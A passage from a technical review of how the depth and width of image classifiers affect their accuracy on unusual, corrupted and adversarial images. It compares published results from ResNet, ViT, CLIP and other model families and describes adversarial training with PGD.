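Squeeze-and-excitation lets a network strengthen or weaken whole channels depending on the image, and Res2Net blocks detect patterns of several sizes at once. The label "32×4d" means that a layer has 32 groups of four channels, and "32×8d" means 32 groups of eight. The DeiT models are vision transformers with 12 blocks each and widths of 192, 384 and 768.

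In all three families with a 152-layer version, most of the gain from depth came between 50 and 101 layers. Widening appears to help more than deepening in this table. Widening ResNeXt added 4.4 points and deepening it added 1.0, with each step roughly doubling the parameters. But ImageNet-A exaggerates small differences between such networks, and at the rate Taori and colleagues measured, about half a point of ordinary accuracy would account for the whole gain from widening. The DeiT steps brought larger gains, but each roughly quadrupled the parameters.

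Input size also affects these comparisons. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) compared modified ResNets with a DeiT model. The ResNets did worse than the DeiT model on ImageNet-A with 224-pixel images, but using larger images, such as 320 pixels across, narrowed the gap considerably. The suggested reason is that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than in ordinary ImageNet photographs. A model family whose larger versions take larger images could therefore improve on this test even if depth and width had no effect.

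Low scores on ImageNet-A were still common years after its release. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that 801 of 962 models scored below 30%, although ImageNet-A accuracy rose quickly among models that exceeded 80% on ImageNet. These figures predate the strongest vision and multimodal models of 2026, so they don't indicate how well current systems perform.

### Images that people need longer to recognise

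Mayo and colleagues asked whether larger networks improve on the images that people find hard, as measured by minimum viewing time (MVT). Raw scores would favour larger networks, so the researchers instead compared how far each network's accuracy fell from ImageNet to ObjectNet, separately for easy and hard images. They plotted the easy gap on the horizontal axis and the hard gap on the vertical axis, with arrows from smaller to larger members of each family. For people, both gaps are near zero.

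Mayo and colleagues concluded that most families of networks generalise better on easy images as they grow but hardly improve on hard ones. In some families, the gap on hard images widened. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, was the exception and came closest to the human result. The researchers did not know why, and noted that the largest CLIP models seemed to start moving away from the human result again.

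The accuracies in their appendix show where the pattern comes from. Here "easy" means an MVT of 17 milliseconds and "hard" means one of 10 seconds:

| Network | Easy: ImageNet | Easy: ObjectNet | Easy gap | Hard: ImageNet | Hard: ObjectNet | Hard gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 76.1% | 18.3 | 49.0% | 20.6% | 28.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 80.3% | 14.1 | 64.7% | 27.0% | 37.7 |
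| ResNet-152 | 93.8% | 85.5% | 8.3 | 72.7% | 30.7% | 42.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | 95.0% | 83.8% | 11.2 | 58.6% | 23.5% | 35.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.2% | 86.3% | 9.9 | 63.5% | 26.4% | 37.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 80.7% | 44.9% | 35.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.6% | 88.9% | 6.7 | 48.6% | 33.6% | 15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 97.5% | 92.3% | 5.2 | 52.2% | 48.4% | 3.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 0.7 | 72.3% | 70.1% | 2.2 |

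From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, accuracy on ObjectNet rose by about the same amount on easy images (9.4 points) and hard ones (10.1 points). On ImageNet, accuracy on hard images rose by 23.7 points, while accuracy on easy images was already near its ceiling. The gap between the two datasets therefore narrowed on easy images and widened on hard ones. Larger ResNets did improve on hard ObjectNet images, so "hardly improving on hard images" is too strong.

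Some of that faster improvement may come from fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned every model except CLIP on the 50 classes in the experiment, using "subsets of the ImageNet training and validation sets". The ImageNet half of the test came from the same validation set. If they used the validation images for training, and not only to monitor it, the fine-tuning data included the ImageNet test photographs, and a larger network could have memorised more of the hard ones. That would widen the gap on hard images in every family except CLIP.

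CLIP's advantage doesn't depend entirely on this, because it also appears on ObjectNet, which the researchers did not use for fine-tuning. CLIP ViT-B/16 recognised 48.4% of the hard ObjectNet images, compared with 26.4% for the ordinary ViT-B/16, although both have 12 blocks of width 768.

"Larger" also means different things for different arrows:

- The step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 adds only depth. It raised accuracy on hard ObjectNet images by 3.7 points.
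- The step from ViT-S to ViT-B adds only width, and raised it by 2.9 points.
- From ViT-B to ViT-L, both grow, and accuracy rose by 18.5 points.
- From CLIP ViT-B/32 to CLIP ViT-B/16, neither grows. The second model simply cuts the image into smaller patches, yet this step accounts for most of the narrowing in CLIP's hard gap.

CLIP's ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 also differ only in depth. From the first to the second, the easy gap shrank from 13.9 to 8.1 points, while the hard gap rose from 7.0 to 8.5. The other families show a similar pattern.

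The paper gives conflicting descriptions of SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels by teaching it to match altered copies of the same picture. It first lists SimCLR among the roughly horizontal families, but later describes a mild improvement that sets it apart from the other non-CLIP models. SimCLR's hard gap was 37.2 points with a ResNet-50, 32.0 with a ResNet-101 and 35.2 with a ResNet-152. The percentages imply that the hard group had only about 249 ImageNet and 345 ObjectNet images, so each gap has a standard error of nearly four points, which is too large to tell which description is right.

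Mayo and colleagues also tested ResNets trained on random portions of ImageNet. With 20% of the training images, ResNet-50 scored 38.3% on the ObjectNet photographs and ResNet-152 scored 38.5%. With 60%, they scored 51.6% and 51.4%. The deeper network was clearly ahead only with the full training set, at 64.5% against 60.0%. Extra depth may help only with a lot of data. However, ResNet-50 gained 7.4 points between 80% and 100% of the data, after gaining only 1.0 between 60% and 80%, so the networks trained on all of ImageNet may also have had a better training recipe.

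Nobody has a good explanation for why some images take people longer to recognise. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labels ImageNet validation photographs on 16 factors, such as pose, background and partial view, and reports similar types of failure across more than 2,200 models. Those labels don't explain viewing time. Mayo and colleagues found the pose label on 21% of the photographs people recognised in 17 milliseconds and on 23% of those that took 10 seconds.

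### Snow, fog and cartoons in gradual steps

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to change pictures gradually, for example from a clear scene to one in heavy snow. They made about 192,000 pictures covering 100 ImageNet classes and 14 types of change. Six were kinds of weather or airborne dust, and eight were styles such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. An automatic filter removed pictures that no longer showed the intended object. Human viewers found that about 1% of the remaining pictures were still wrong.

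The gradual steps let the researchers find the point at which a network first fails on a given picture. Failures increased slowly with more snow but suddenly with stronger cartoon style, perhaps because networks began classifying the pictures as "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. The ranking of networks also changed with the strength of some effects. For example, an ordinary ViT did better than its rivals on mildly painted pictures but worse on strongly painted ones.

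Several families in the study have steps that change only depth or only width. The table gives their relative corruption error, with AlexNet at 100, and their accuracy at the strongest level:

| Family | What grows | Relative error | Accuracy at strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt tiny, small | depth (18, 36 blocks) | 80.9, 60.9 | 77%, 80% |
| ConvNeXt small, base, large | width | 60.9, 68.6, 67.2 | 80%, 79%, 80% |
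| DeiT3 small, medium, base | width (384, 512, 768) | 74.7, 75.8, 61.0 | 77%, 78%, 79% |
| ResNet-50, -101, -152 | depth | 94.5, 84.2, 79.0 | 72%, 73%, 73% |

ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, improved with depth but not with width. DeiT3, a vision transformer with an updated training recipe, improved with width. The ResNets seem to benefit from depth in relative error, but their accuracy at the strongest level hardly changed. Part of the apparent benefit arises because ResNet-152 had lower accuracy on the unaltered images, 89% against 91% for ResNet-50, so its accuracy fell by less.

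Dünkel and colleagues then tested whether size still mattered after controlling for ordinary accuracy. They calculated a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities are related after removing what a third explains. In the DeiT3 family, the partial correlation between size and accuracy on altered images was −0.36. They concluded that larger models did better because they were more accurate in general, and that the extra parameters gave no further benefit. DeiT3 has only five sizes, so the exact figure means little, but there is no sign of a separate benefit from size.

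### Sculptures of televisions

The gain from a larger network may be concentrated in a few unusual images. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?*, looked for ImageNet images on which ViT-L improved most over ViT-B. They compared both with a ViT-B that processed each original image and an enlarged copy cut into four tiles, then combined the results. This adds computation without changing the network's depth or width.

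Most of the photographs on which only ViT-L improved either showed an object in a rare form, such as a sculpture of a television or a flute, or had a debatable label, such as a bottle that could be lotion or a soap dispenser. On the photographs with debatable labels, ViT-L may simply have memorized which label ImageNet tends to use. The rare objects are better evidence that size helps on hard images, but the researchers identified both types by eye and did not measure accuracy on them separately.

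A smaller network could often make up the difference in overall accuracy if it saw several image sizes during pre-training:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy, trained with labels | ImageNet accuracy, DINOv2 training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 80.3% | 77.6% |
| Base, two image sizes added after pre-training | 81.1% | 78.4% |
| Base, two image sizes during pre-training | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Large | 81.6% | 81.9% |

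When pre-trained with labels, the smaller network overtook the larger one, and with DINOv2, which pre-trains without labels, it closed about two thirds of the gap. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that smaller models can match larger ones on rare images. But their scores are for ImageNet as a whole, so smaller models could still struggle with the televisions.

### A family that grows only in width

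Large vision transformers usually have more blocks than small ones, but AIMv2, a family trained to predict an image piece by piece, has 24 blocks at every size and grows only in width. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) compared the insides of AIMv2 networks with those of four other families, but did not test robustness.

The researchers showed each network striped patterns at 36 angles and checked, block by block, whether patterns with similar angles produced similar internal responses. In most families, the link between angle and response strengthened in the early blocks, then weakened as the features became more abstract. When they plotted this link against relative depth, so that the midpoint of a 12-block network lined up with the midpoint of a 40-block one, small and large networks in the same family had almost identical curves. The exception was AIMv2, whose curve changed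 substantially with size.

Adding depth may stretch the same sequence of processing over more layers, but adding width doesn't always seem to change the sequence. Some models in the other families also differ only in width. The small and base versions of DeiT III (DeiT3) both have 12 blocks, for example, and their curves overlapped. The change in AIMv2's sequence may therefore come from its training method rather than its width. Mohan and colleagues found that the training method had the strongest effect on these curves.

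### The same shape with different training

Networks with the same depth and width can differ more in robustness than the smallest and largest networks in a family. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, scored 7.3% on ImageNet-A, higher than the ordinary ResNet-152. Pre-training on a dataset about ten times the size of ImageNet raised ResNet-50's score to 11.41%.

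The pattern is the same on the other tests. Mayo and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on a very large set of loosely labelled web photographs. It recognised 47.2% of the hard ObjectNet images, compared with 27.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 30.7% for ResNet-152. In *CNS-Bench*, an ordinary ViT-B/16 and DeiT3-base had the same shape and were both trained only on ImageNet, but their relative errors were 92.6 and 61.0. That difference is larger than the range from DeiT3-small to DeiT3-huge.

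Training effects this large make comparisons within a family unreliable whenever the training recipe changes with size. Developers commonly give larger networks stronger safeguards against overfitting, bigger input images or more data. In an extreme case from *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), a ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) trained on ImageNet scored 10.2% on ImageNet-A, while the largest model trained on about a billion Instagram pictures scored 61.0%. The second model was also wider, so these two scores don't show how much of the difference came from data and how much from width.

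Statistical adjustment is limited because most families have only three to five sizes, usually with one published network at each. Even when a family uses the same training recipe throughout, 100 more layers might seem to help when any other use of the same budget would have helped as much. To find out, researchers have to train the networks themselves, varying depth and width while keeping the data and recipe fixed.

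## Experiments that change only depth or width

Training networks from scratch with the same recipe avoids most of the problems with comparing downloaded models. It also takes a lot of compute, so many of these experiments use small networks and small images. Most of the experiments test only ordinary images, so they provide more evidence about the general effects of depth and width than about robustness.

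### Depth and width on CIFAR thumbnails

Nguyen and colleagues trained residual networks with 25 combinations of depth and width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes. At width 1, the three stages of a network have 16, 32 and 64 channels, and at width 10 they have ten times as many.

On CIFAR-100, going from 32 to 164 layers at width 1 raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.9%. Going from width 1 to width 10 at 14 layers raised it from 67.8% to 80.2%. The increase in width gave the larger gain, but it also added far more parameters, so the two gains are not directly comparable. By the usual calculation for these networks, the extra layers raised the number of parameters from about 0.47 million to 2.6 million, and the extra channels raised it from about 0.18 million to 17 million.

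A fairer comparison uses three of the networks that happen to be similar in size:

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 layers, width 1 | 2.6 million | 94.4% | 73.9% |
| 38 layers, width 2 | 2.2 million | 95.1% | 75.9% |
| 14 layers, width 4 | 2.8 million | 95.4% | 77.0% |

The wide network is still more accurate, by 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 but only 1.0 on CIFAR-10. It needs about 9% more multiplications than the 164-layer network, too small a difference to explain much of the gap.

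Depth helped the thin networks. At width 1, going from 14 to 38 layers raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 4.5 points. At width 8, accuracy rose from 80.0% at 14 layers to a peak of 80.9% at 26, then fell to 79.8% at 38. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's results, too, the benefit of adding layers depended on the network's width.

Widening a network normally adds weights too, so the benefit could come from the width or from the extra weights. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, separated the two by making wider networks sparse. For example, a 128-channel layer with a random three quarters of its weights fixed at zero has as many remaining weights as an ordinary 64-channel layer. Width mattered more than the number of weights, as long as the network could still fit its training images well. Like the CIFAR results above, this finding concerns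 ordinary accuracy.

### Different mistakes at the same accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues' deep and wide CIFAR-10 networks tended to get different images wrong despite being equally accurate. Across 200 copies of each, the 62-layer networks averaged 94.09% accuracy and the double-width 14-layer networks averaged 94.08%.

Any two groups of networks would differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers also compared two separate groups of 100 deep networks. The deep and wide groups differed much more than the two deep groups did. Depth and width therefore affect which images a network gets wrong, even when they don't change the number of errors.

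Making the network deeper or wider helped most on images that smaller networks often got right but sometimes missed. On some other images, the larger networks were wrong more often than the smaller ones.

In their ImageNet experiment, Nguyen and colleagues started from ResNet-50 and changed only the third of its four stages. The deep version had 17 blocks in that stage instead of 6, and the wide version had 2.8 times as many channels. The wide version probably had more parameters, because multiplying the channels by 2.8 gives each 3 × 3 layer nearly eight times as many weights. Across 50 copies of each version, the deep networks averaged 78.00% accuracy and the wide ones 77.97%.

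The two designs differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance. Three of the five classes where the wide networks had the largest advantage were scenes: seashore, library and bookshop. The wide networks scored 74.9% on the 68 classes of structures and geological formations, and the deep ones scored 74.6%. The deep networks did better on the 62 classes of consumer goods, scoring 72.4% against 72.1%. Both scored 81.6% on dogs.

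These differences are real but tiny. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points across 68 classes is about ten images. Class membership explained only 11% of the variation in how the two designs did on individual images. Most of the differences were specific to particular images, for reasons nobody has identified.

All the test images in this study were ordinary. The 400 CIFAR-10 networks had the same training data and almost exactly the same accuracy, so running them on blurred or noisy images would have been a nearly ideal test of whether depth or width gives more natural robustness, with no further training.

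### Blocks of nearly identical layers

The same researchers looked inside the networks to see what the extra layers and channels were doing. They showed a network a set of images and recorded each layer's response to each image. For each layer, they made a table, *K*, of how similar its responses were for every pair of images. Two layers process the images in a similar way if their tables have the same pattern. The measure of this is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

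CKA(*K*, *L*) = ⟨*K*′, *L*′⟩ / (‖*K*′‖ ‖*L*′‖)

*K* and *L* are the tables for the two layers, and the prime means that the row and column averages have been subtracted. The numerator adds up the products of matching entries, and the denominator corrects for their overall size. A value of 1 means the two layers arrange the images in the same way, even if they have different numbers of channels.

In small networks, layers that were further apart had less similar representations. In very deep or very wide networks, many consecutive layers, mostly in the last two stages, had almost the same representation. Nguyen and colleagues call this the block structure. It also appeared in wide networks without residual connections, so residual connections are not the only cause.

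The block structure seems to be a sign of spare capacity. When the researchers trained the same architectures on less data, blocks appeared in networks that had been too small to show them before. The block structure therefore depends on a network's size relative to the amount of training data. On CIFAR-100, thin networks had to be deeper than on CIFAR-10 before a block appeared.

Two further tests support this reading. Linear probes became steadily more accurate from layer to layer in networks without the block structure, but barely improved within the block structure in networks that had it. The researchers then deleted residual blocks one at a time from the end of each stage. Deleting them from the middle stage reduced accuracy only slightly in networks with the block structure, and more in other networks.

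The layers in a block resemble each other because a single pattern of variation dominates their responses. The test images could be arranged along one line so that their positions account for most of the differences in how a layer responds to them. Each layer in the block passes this arrangement on to the next. When the researchers removed the pattern mathematically, the similarity between the layers almost disappeared. The layers were still applying nonlinear steps, so they weren't just copying their input.

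A network's layer count can overstate how much useful processing it does. On CIFAR-100, going from 110 to 164 layers changed accuracy from 74.0% to 73.9%, as we'd expect if the added layers were mostly redundant. These experiments used only ordinary CIFAR images, so they did not test whether such layers also make a representation less useful for other datasets.

### When more layers raise the error

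Extra depth sometimes makes a network worse, rather than only wasting computation. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) trained residual networks with 10 to 100 layers on half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They trained until the networks fitted those images almost perfectly, then measured the error on ordinary test images.

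In networks with 16, 32 or 64 channels in the first stage, test error fell to a minimum as depth increased, then rose again. The difficulty of training deep networks can't explain the rise, because the deep networks had no trouble fitting the training images. Increasing width, by contrast, lowered test error in networks that already fitted the training set.

The error measure here was squared error, which compares all the network's output scores with the ideal ones and can get worse while most predicted labels stay correct. But in a simpler kind of convolutional network, with no shortcuts and no shrinking of the grid, accuracy also dropped sharply beyond a certain depth on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 (ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels). With enough layers, some of these networks did no better than a network with no convolutions. Nichani (2021) reaches the same conclusion in *An Empirical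 and Theoretical Analysis of the Role of Depth*, a master's-level treatment of the same experiments.

This seems to conflict with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, whose thin networks improved up to 110 layers and then levelled off. One likely reason is that the networks differed in how completely they fitted their training data. When Nichani and colleagues used only eight channels in the first stage, even their deep networks did not fit the training set fully, and the test error levelled off without clearly rising. Nguyen and colleagues' networks were also thin, and were trained on twice as many images. Extra depth may do harm only when a network has more capacity than it needs to fit its training data.

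Nichani and colleagues found that larger filters, which add weights without adding layers or channels, also raised test error. Adding blocks to the third stage raised it more than adding them to the first. Layers near the end work on a smaller grid, so each filter combines information from a larger part of the original image.

To explain the curve, they analysed a much simpler model: a convolutional network with infinitely many channels and no nonlinear steps. Such a network makes predictions by comparing a new image *x* with each training image *x*′ using the formula

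*K*(*x*, *x*′) = *x*ᵀ Θ_*D* *x*′

Here Θ_*D* is a table that sets how much each pair of pixels counts in the comparison, and it changes with the depth *D*. In the version that averages over the image at the end, a network with no convolutional layers compares only the overall brightness of the two images. As depth grows, the comparison depends more on small neighbourhoods of pixels. At infinite depth, it compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place. The best depth is in between, where the neighbourhoods are the right size for the task. On handwritten zeros and ones, test error was lowest at about the depth where the table best matched the true rule.

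This explanation depends on the network treating everything beyond the image's edge as zero. If the image wraps around at the edges instead, depth has no effect on the comparison in this model. Unlike the model, real networks have nonlinear steps and a limited number of channels.

### Trading depth for width at a fixed size

More recent experiments compare ways of dividing a fixed budget between depth and width. *Falcon Perception* does this for a task other than classification. Its transformer receives a picture and a phrase, such as "purple box", and must find every matching object. The table combines the paper's two experiments. Scores measure how well the network judged whether any matching object was present, with 100 being perfect.

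| Width | Score with 20 layers | Score with about 300 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 46.4 | 52.4 (72 layers) |
| 448 | 48.2 | 50.0 (54 layers) |
| 512 | 49.8 | 54.0 (42 layers) |
| 768 | 53.2 | 53.2 (20 layers) |
| 896 | 52.4 | 50.8 (14 layers) |

Only width changes down the middle column, and only depth changes across a row. Starting from 20 layers of width 384, doubling the width added 6.8 points and increasing the depth to 72 layers added 6.0. Doubling the width multiplies the number of weights in the layers by 4, and the increase in depth multiplies it by 3.6, so the two changes gave about the same gain per added parameter.

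*Falcon Perception* concludes that networks with balanced depth and width work best, and that neither dimension can make up for a lack of the other. The scores are too uneven to support much more than that. The 54-layer network did worse than both the 42-layer and 72-layer networks. The paper attributes this to an unfavourable combination of depth and width, but with only one score for each shape, random variation between training runs is at least as good an explanation. The test covered a wide range of objects and phrases, but it did not compare familiar images with OOD ones.

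Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a more efficient experimental design to study vision transformers. They started with a large network of 40 blocks and width 1,968, then reduced one dimension at a time while keeping the others large enough not to limit performance. Their fitted exponents imply that a hundredfold increase in compute requires about 8 times the depth and 2.8 times the width. A network of about 400 million parameters built on this principle reached 90.3% on ImageNet, outperforming a conventional model 2.5 times its size with the same pre-training compute.

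The exponents came mainly from ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Among small models, the best shape for classification was not the best for describing images or answering questions about them, so it may not be the best for OOD images either.

Depth and width also had different effects at the same network size in a small comparison in *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025). Two transformers with about 3.8 million parameters each learned 100 ImageNet classes in successive groups. The one with 11 blocks was slightly better at learning new classes than a wider one with 5 blocks (79.5% against 79.0%), but it forgot slightly more of the old ones. Both differences are about a point or less, and neither network was tested on OOD images.

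### Birds on the wrong background

A classifier can do well on average and still fail on unusual combinations within its own dataset. The Waterbirds dataset was built to show this. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a network can get many images right by looking at the background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

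Larger networks may do worse on these rare images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that growing a network well past the point where it fits its training set can raise the error on minority groups while lowering the average error. They attribute this to training favouring solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A big network can use the background to classify the majority and memorise the 56 exceptions, so it has no general rule for a new waterbird on land.

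Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested depth and width separately. They compared ResNets and VGG networks of several depths, and varied the width of ResNet-18 from a quarter of the standard number of channels to the full number. They also varied the width of MobileNet, a small convolutional network designed for phones. Within each series, they kept the training settings the same and measured worst-group error, the error rate on the combination of object and background that the network handles worst.

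Among networks pre-trained on ImageNet, worst-group error on Waterbirds fell as either depth or width increased. ResNet-152's error was about 18% lower than ResNet-18's. Among networks trained from random weights, neither depth nor width made a noticeable difference. On two tasks with photographs of celebrities' faces, network size made little difference with or without pre-training.

Pham and colleagues found no sign that larger networks harm the rare group under ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues saw this harm when they gave rare images extra weight during training, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Together they suggest that the training method determines whether extra size is harmful.

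The improvement on Waterbirds may also come more from pre-training than from size. A larger ResNet learns more from ImageNet, so it starts the bird task with better features. In one comparison by Pham and colleagues, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds. They cite 84.6% for a method that uses the group labels to focus on the worst group. That difference is far larger than any they found from changing size.

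These test images show whether a model relies on the background that usually appears with an object, which is one cause of OOD failure. They are not OOD in the usual sense, because they come from the same artificial collection as the training images.

### Deeper networks and misleading scenes

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, used altered images to test for the same weakness. They cut objects such as grand pianos and school buses out of ImageNet validation photographs and placed each object on a white background, in a scene where it would normally occur, or in one where it would not. Seven ResNets with 6 to 152 layers then classified the altered images.

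All the networks did worst when the scene didn't match the object. Performance dropped less from matching to mismatched scenes for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-6. ResNet-6 did better with a matching scene than with a plain white background, so it was probably using the scene as a clue to the object.

Two changes to the images support that explanation. Adding noise to the object lowered accuracy modestly when the background matched the object, but severely when it didn't. Adding noise to a mismatched background improved accuracy. The researchers also slid a grey square across each image and measured how much the score for the correct label changed. Covering the background changed the score less in the deeper networks.

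People saw similar images for 32 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled pattern. They identified objects best on white backgrounds, less well in matching scenes, and worst in mismatched ones. The deep networks did about as well with matching scenes as with white backgrounds, so their results did not match the human pattern exactly. Scoring also differed, since people chose from 27 names, while a network counted as correct if the right label was among its top five out of 1,000.

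This is some of the most direct evidence that depth helps with misleading backgrounds, but it has several weaknesses. Seijdel and colleagues trained ResNet-6 themselves and downloaded the other six networks. ResNet-6 has no residual connection, and the networks with 50 or more layers use a different type of block. The deeper networks were also more accurate in general, and the researchers did not match the networks on ordinary accuracy. If a network classifies nearly every image correctly, its accuracy can't differ much between backgrounds.

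Their second experiment was better controlled. They trained ResNets with 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers on about 9,000 pictures of birds, elephants, zebras and horses, ten times each. One training set had whole photographs, and the other had only the cut-out animals. The two shallowest networks took longer to reach their final accuracy on whole photographs than on cut-outs, but the difference was small for the deeper networks, which seemed to learn to separate the animal from its surroundings themselves. In pictures of the networks' internal responses, the background faded gradually from layer to layer.

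That experiment measured learning on ordinary photographs, not accuracy on mismatched scenes. Neither experiment varied width, so we don't know whether a wide 10-layer network would have learned to ignore the background just as well. Seijdel and colleagues also found that a shallower network that reused some of its layers behaved much like ResNet-18, which suggests that repeated processing may matter more than having many different layers.

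### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C under one recipe

The obvious experiment would be to train a family of deep networks and a family of wide ones with the same recipe, match them on ordinary accuracy, and test them on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. No published experiment seems to do all of this. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. It trained 49 existing designs on ImageNet with the same settings and tested them on several sets of difficult images.

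They found that larger networks were more robust in almost every family. That finding doesn't separate the effects of depth and width, but their rankings allow one comparison between two ways of enlarging ResNet-101. ResNet-152 is deeper, while WideResNet-101 has the same depth but twice as many channels in its 3 × 3 layers.

| Test | WideResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 2nd | 4th |
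| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 2nd | 3rd |
| ImageNet-P (small gradual changes) | 2nd | 3rd |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled ResNet-50) | below 5th | 5th |

The wide network did better on ordinary images and corrupted ones (ImageNet-C), but the deep network did better on ImageNet-A with about half as many parameters. This could mean that depth helps with unusual photographs. But rankings don't show the size of the gap, and small differences between ResNets are unreliable on ImageNet-A because of how its makers filtered it. The wide network's lead on ImageNet-C may just reflect its higher accuracy on ordinary images.

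Tang and colleagues also report that larger versions of some of the lightweight families were no more robust than smaller ones. Several of those families, including MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, come in versions that differ in width. Increasing width alone may therefore not always improve robustness, at least in very small networks.

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) tested existing ResNets, and its results suggest that the benefit of depth levels off. The test altered images in five ways, such as changing the contrast, removing fine detail or adding noise. Average relative robustness, where higher is better, rose from 0.561 for ResNet-18 to 0.626 for ResNet-34. It was 0.665 for ResNet-101 and 0.649 for ResNet-152. ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 both classified 98.9% of the unaltered images correctly, so ordinary accuracy does not easily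 explain the difference in their robustness. However, the two networks use different blocks, and scores this close to 100% could hide a real difference in ability.

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) trained ResNet-50s of one, two and four times the standard width on ImageNet, then adapted them to other datasets. As width increased, performance on the new datasets levelled off or fell for ordinary networks, but kept improving for networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. The paper cites earlier work by Azizpour and colleagues in which greater depth improved this kind of transfer and greater width harmed it. Adapting to a new dataset involves further training on it, so this is an easier test than recognising OOD images without such training.

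*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a small convolutional network that detects waves beneath the sea surface in satellite radar images. Because the detector has to work in new places, its developers tested it on sites kept out of training. Doubling the network's width raised precision, the share of detections that were correct, from 0.832 to 0.868. Tripling or quadrupling the original width changed precision by only 0.006 in either direction, which was within the margin the developers had set in advance. They did not vary depth, and they stopped widening partly because the network was starting to fit its training sites too closely.

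The clearest separation of depth from width on OOD data comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), which studied small transformers that classified sequences of brackets rather than images. A network could learn to check that the brackets were properly nested, or only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. Its answers on new sequences showed which rule it had learned. Depth had a substantial effect on the rule. Networks with two layers were the most likely to learn proper nesting, while those with three behaved in more complicated ways. Width had no significant effect at any depth, but width here meant the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different positions, and not the number of channels, as it would in an image classifier.

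## Depth and width in adversarially trained networks

Researchers have trained hundreds of networks that differ only in depth or only in width to study robustness to adversarial images, but have not done so for blurred or unusual images. Shihua Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 1,200 networks for *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, including networks with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings.

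An attacker normally computes adversarial images separately for each network, using that network's weights, so, unlike with ImageNet-A, one network's mistakes don't affect the test for the others. But adversarial robustness differs from natural robustness, so we may not be able to infer from these experiments which networks classify images with fog or odd poses more accurately.

### Training on the worst nearby image

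Ordinary training leaves networks with almost no resistance to a strong attack, so comparing ordinary deep and wide networks would mostly mean comparing scores near zero. Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2018, replaces each training image with the worst version an attacker could make of it:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

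Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, *θ* the network's weights and *δ* the attacker's change to the image. *L* is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker may shift each colour value by at most *ε*, usually 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The inner maximisation finds the change within that limit that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

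Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random change within the limit. It then works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves the value slightly in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, repeated these adjustments ten times for each image at every training step, which makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

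Researchers also use PGD to test networks. A PGD-20 score is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after 20 such steps. PGD can miss a change that would make the network mislabel an image, so the score may overstate robustness but can't understate it. AutoAttack is stricter because it runs four different attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. Stronger attacks can give much lower scores. One WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained scored 71.08% against PGD-20 and 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks that included parts of AutoAttack.

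Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained WRN-28-10 in the same study correctly labelled about 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 50.8% of attacked ones. Zagoruyko and Komodakis's version, trained without attacks, correctly labelled 96% of the unaltered images.

### Twelve networks on a grid

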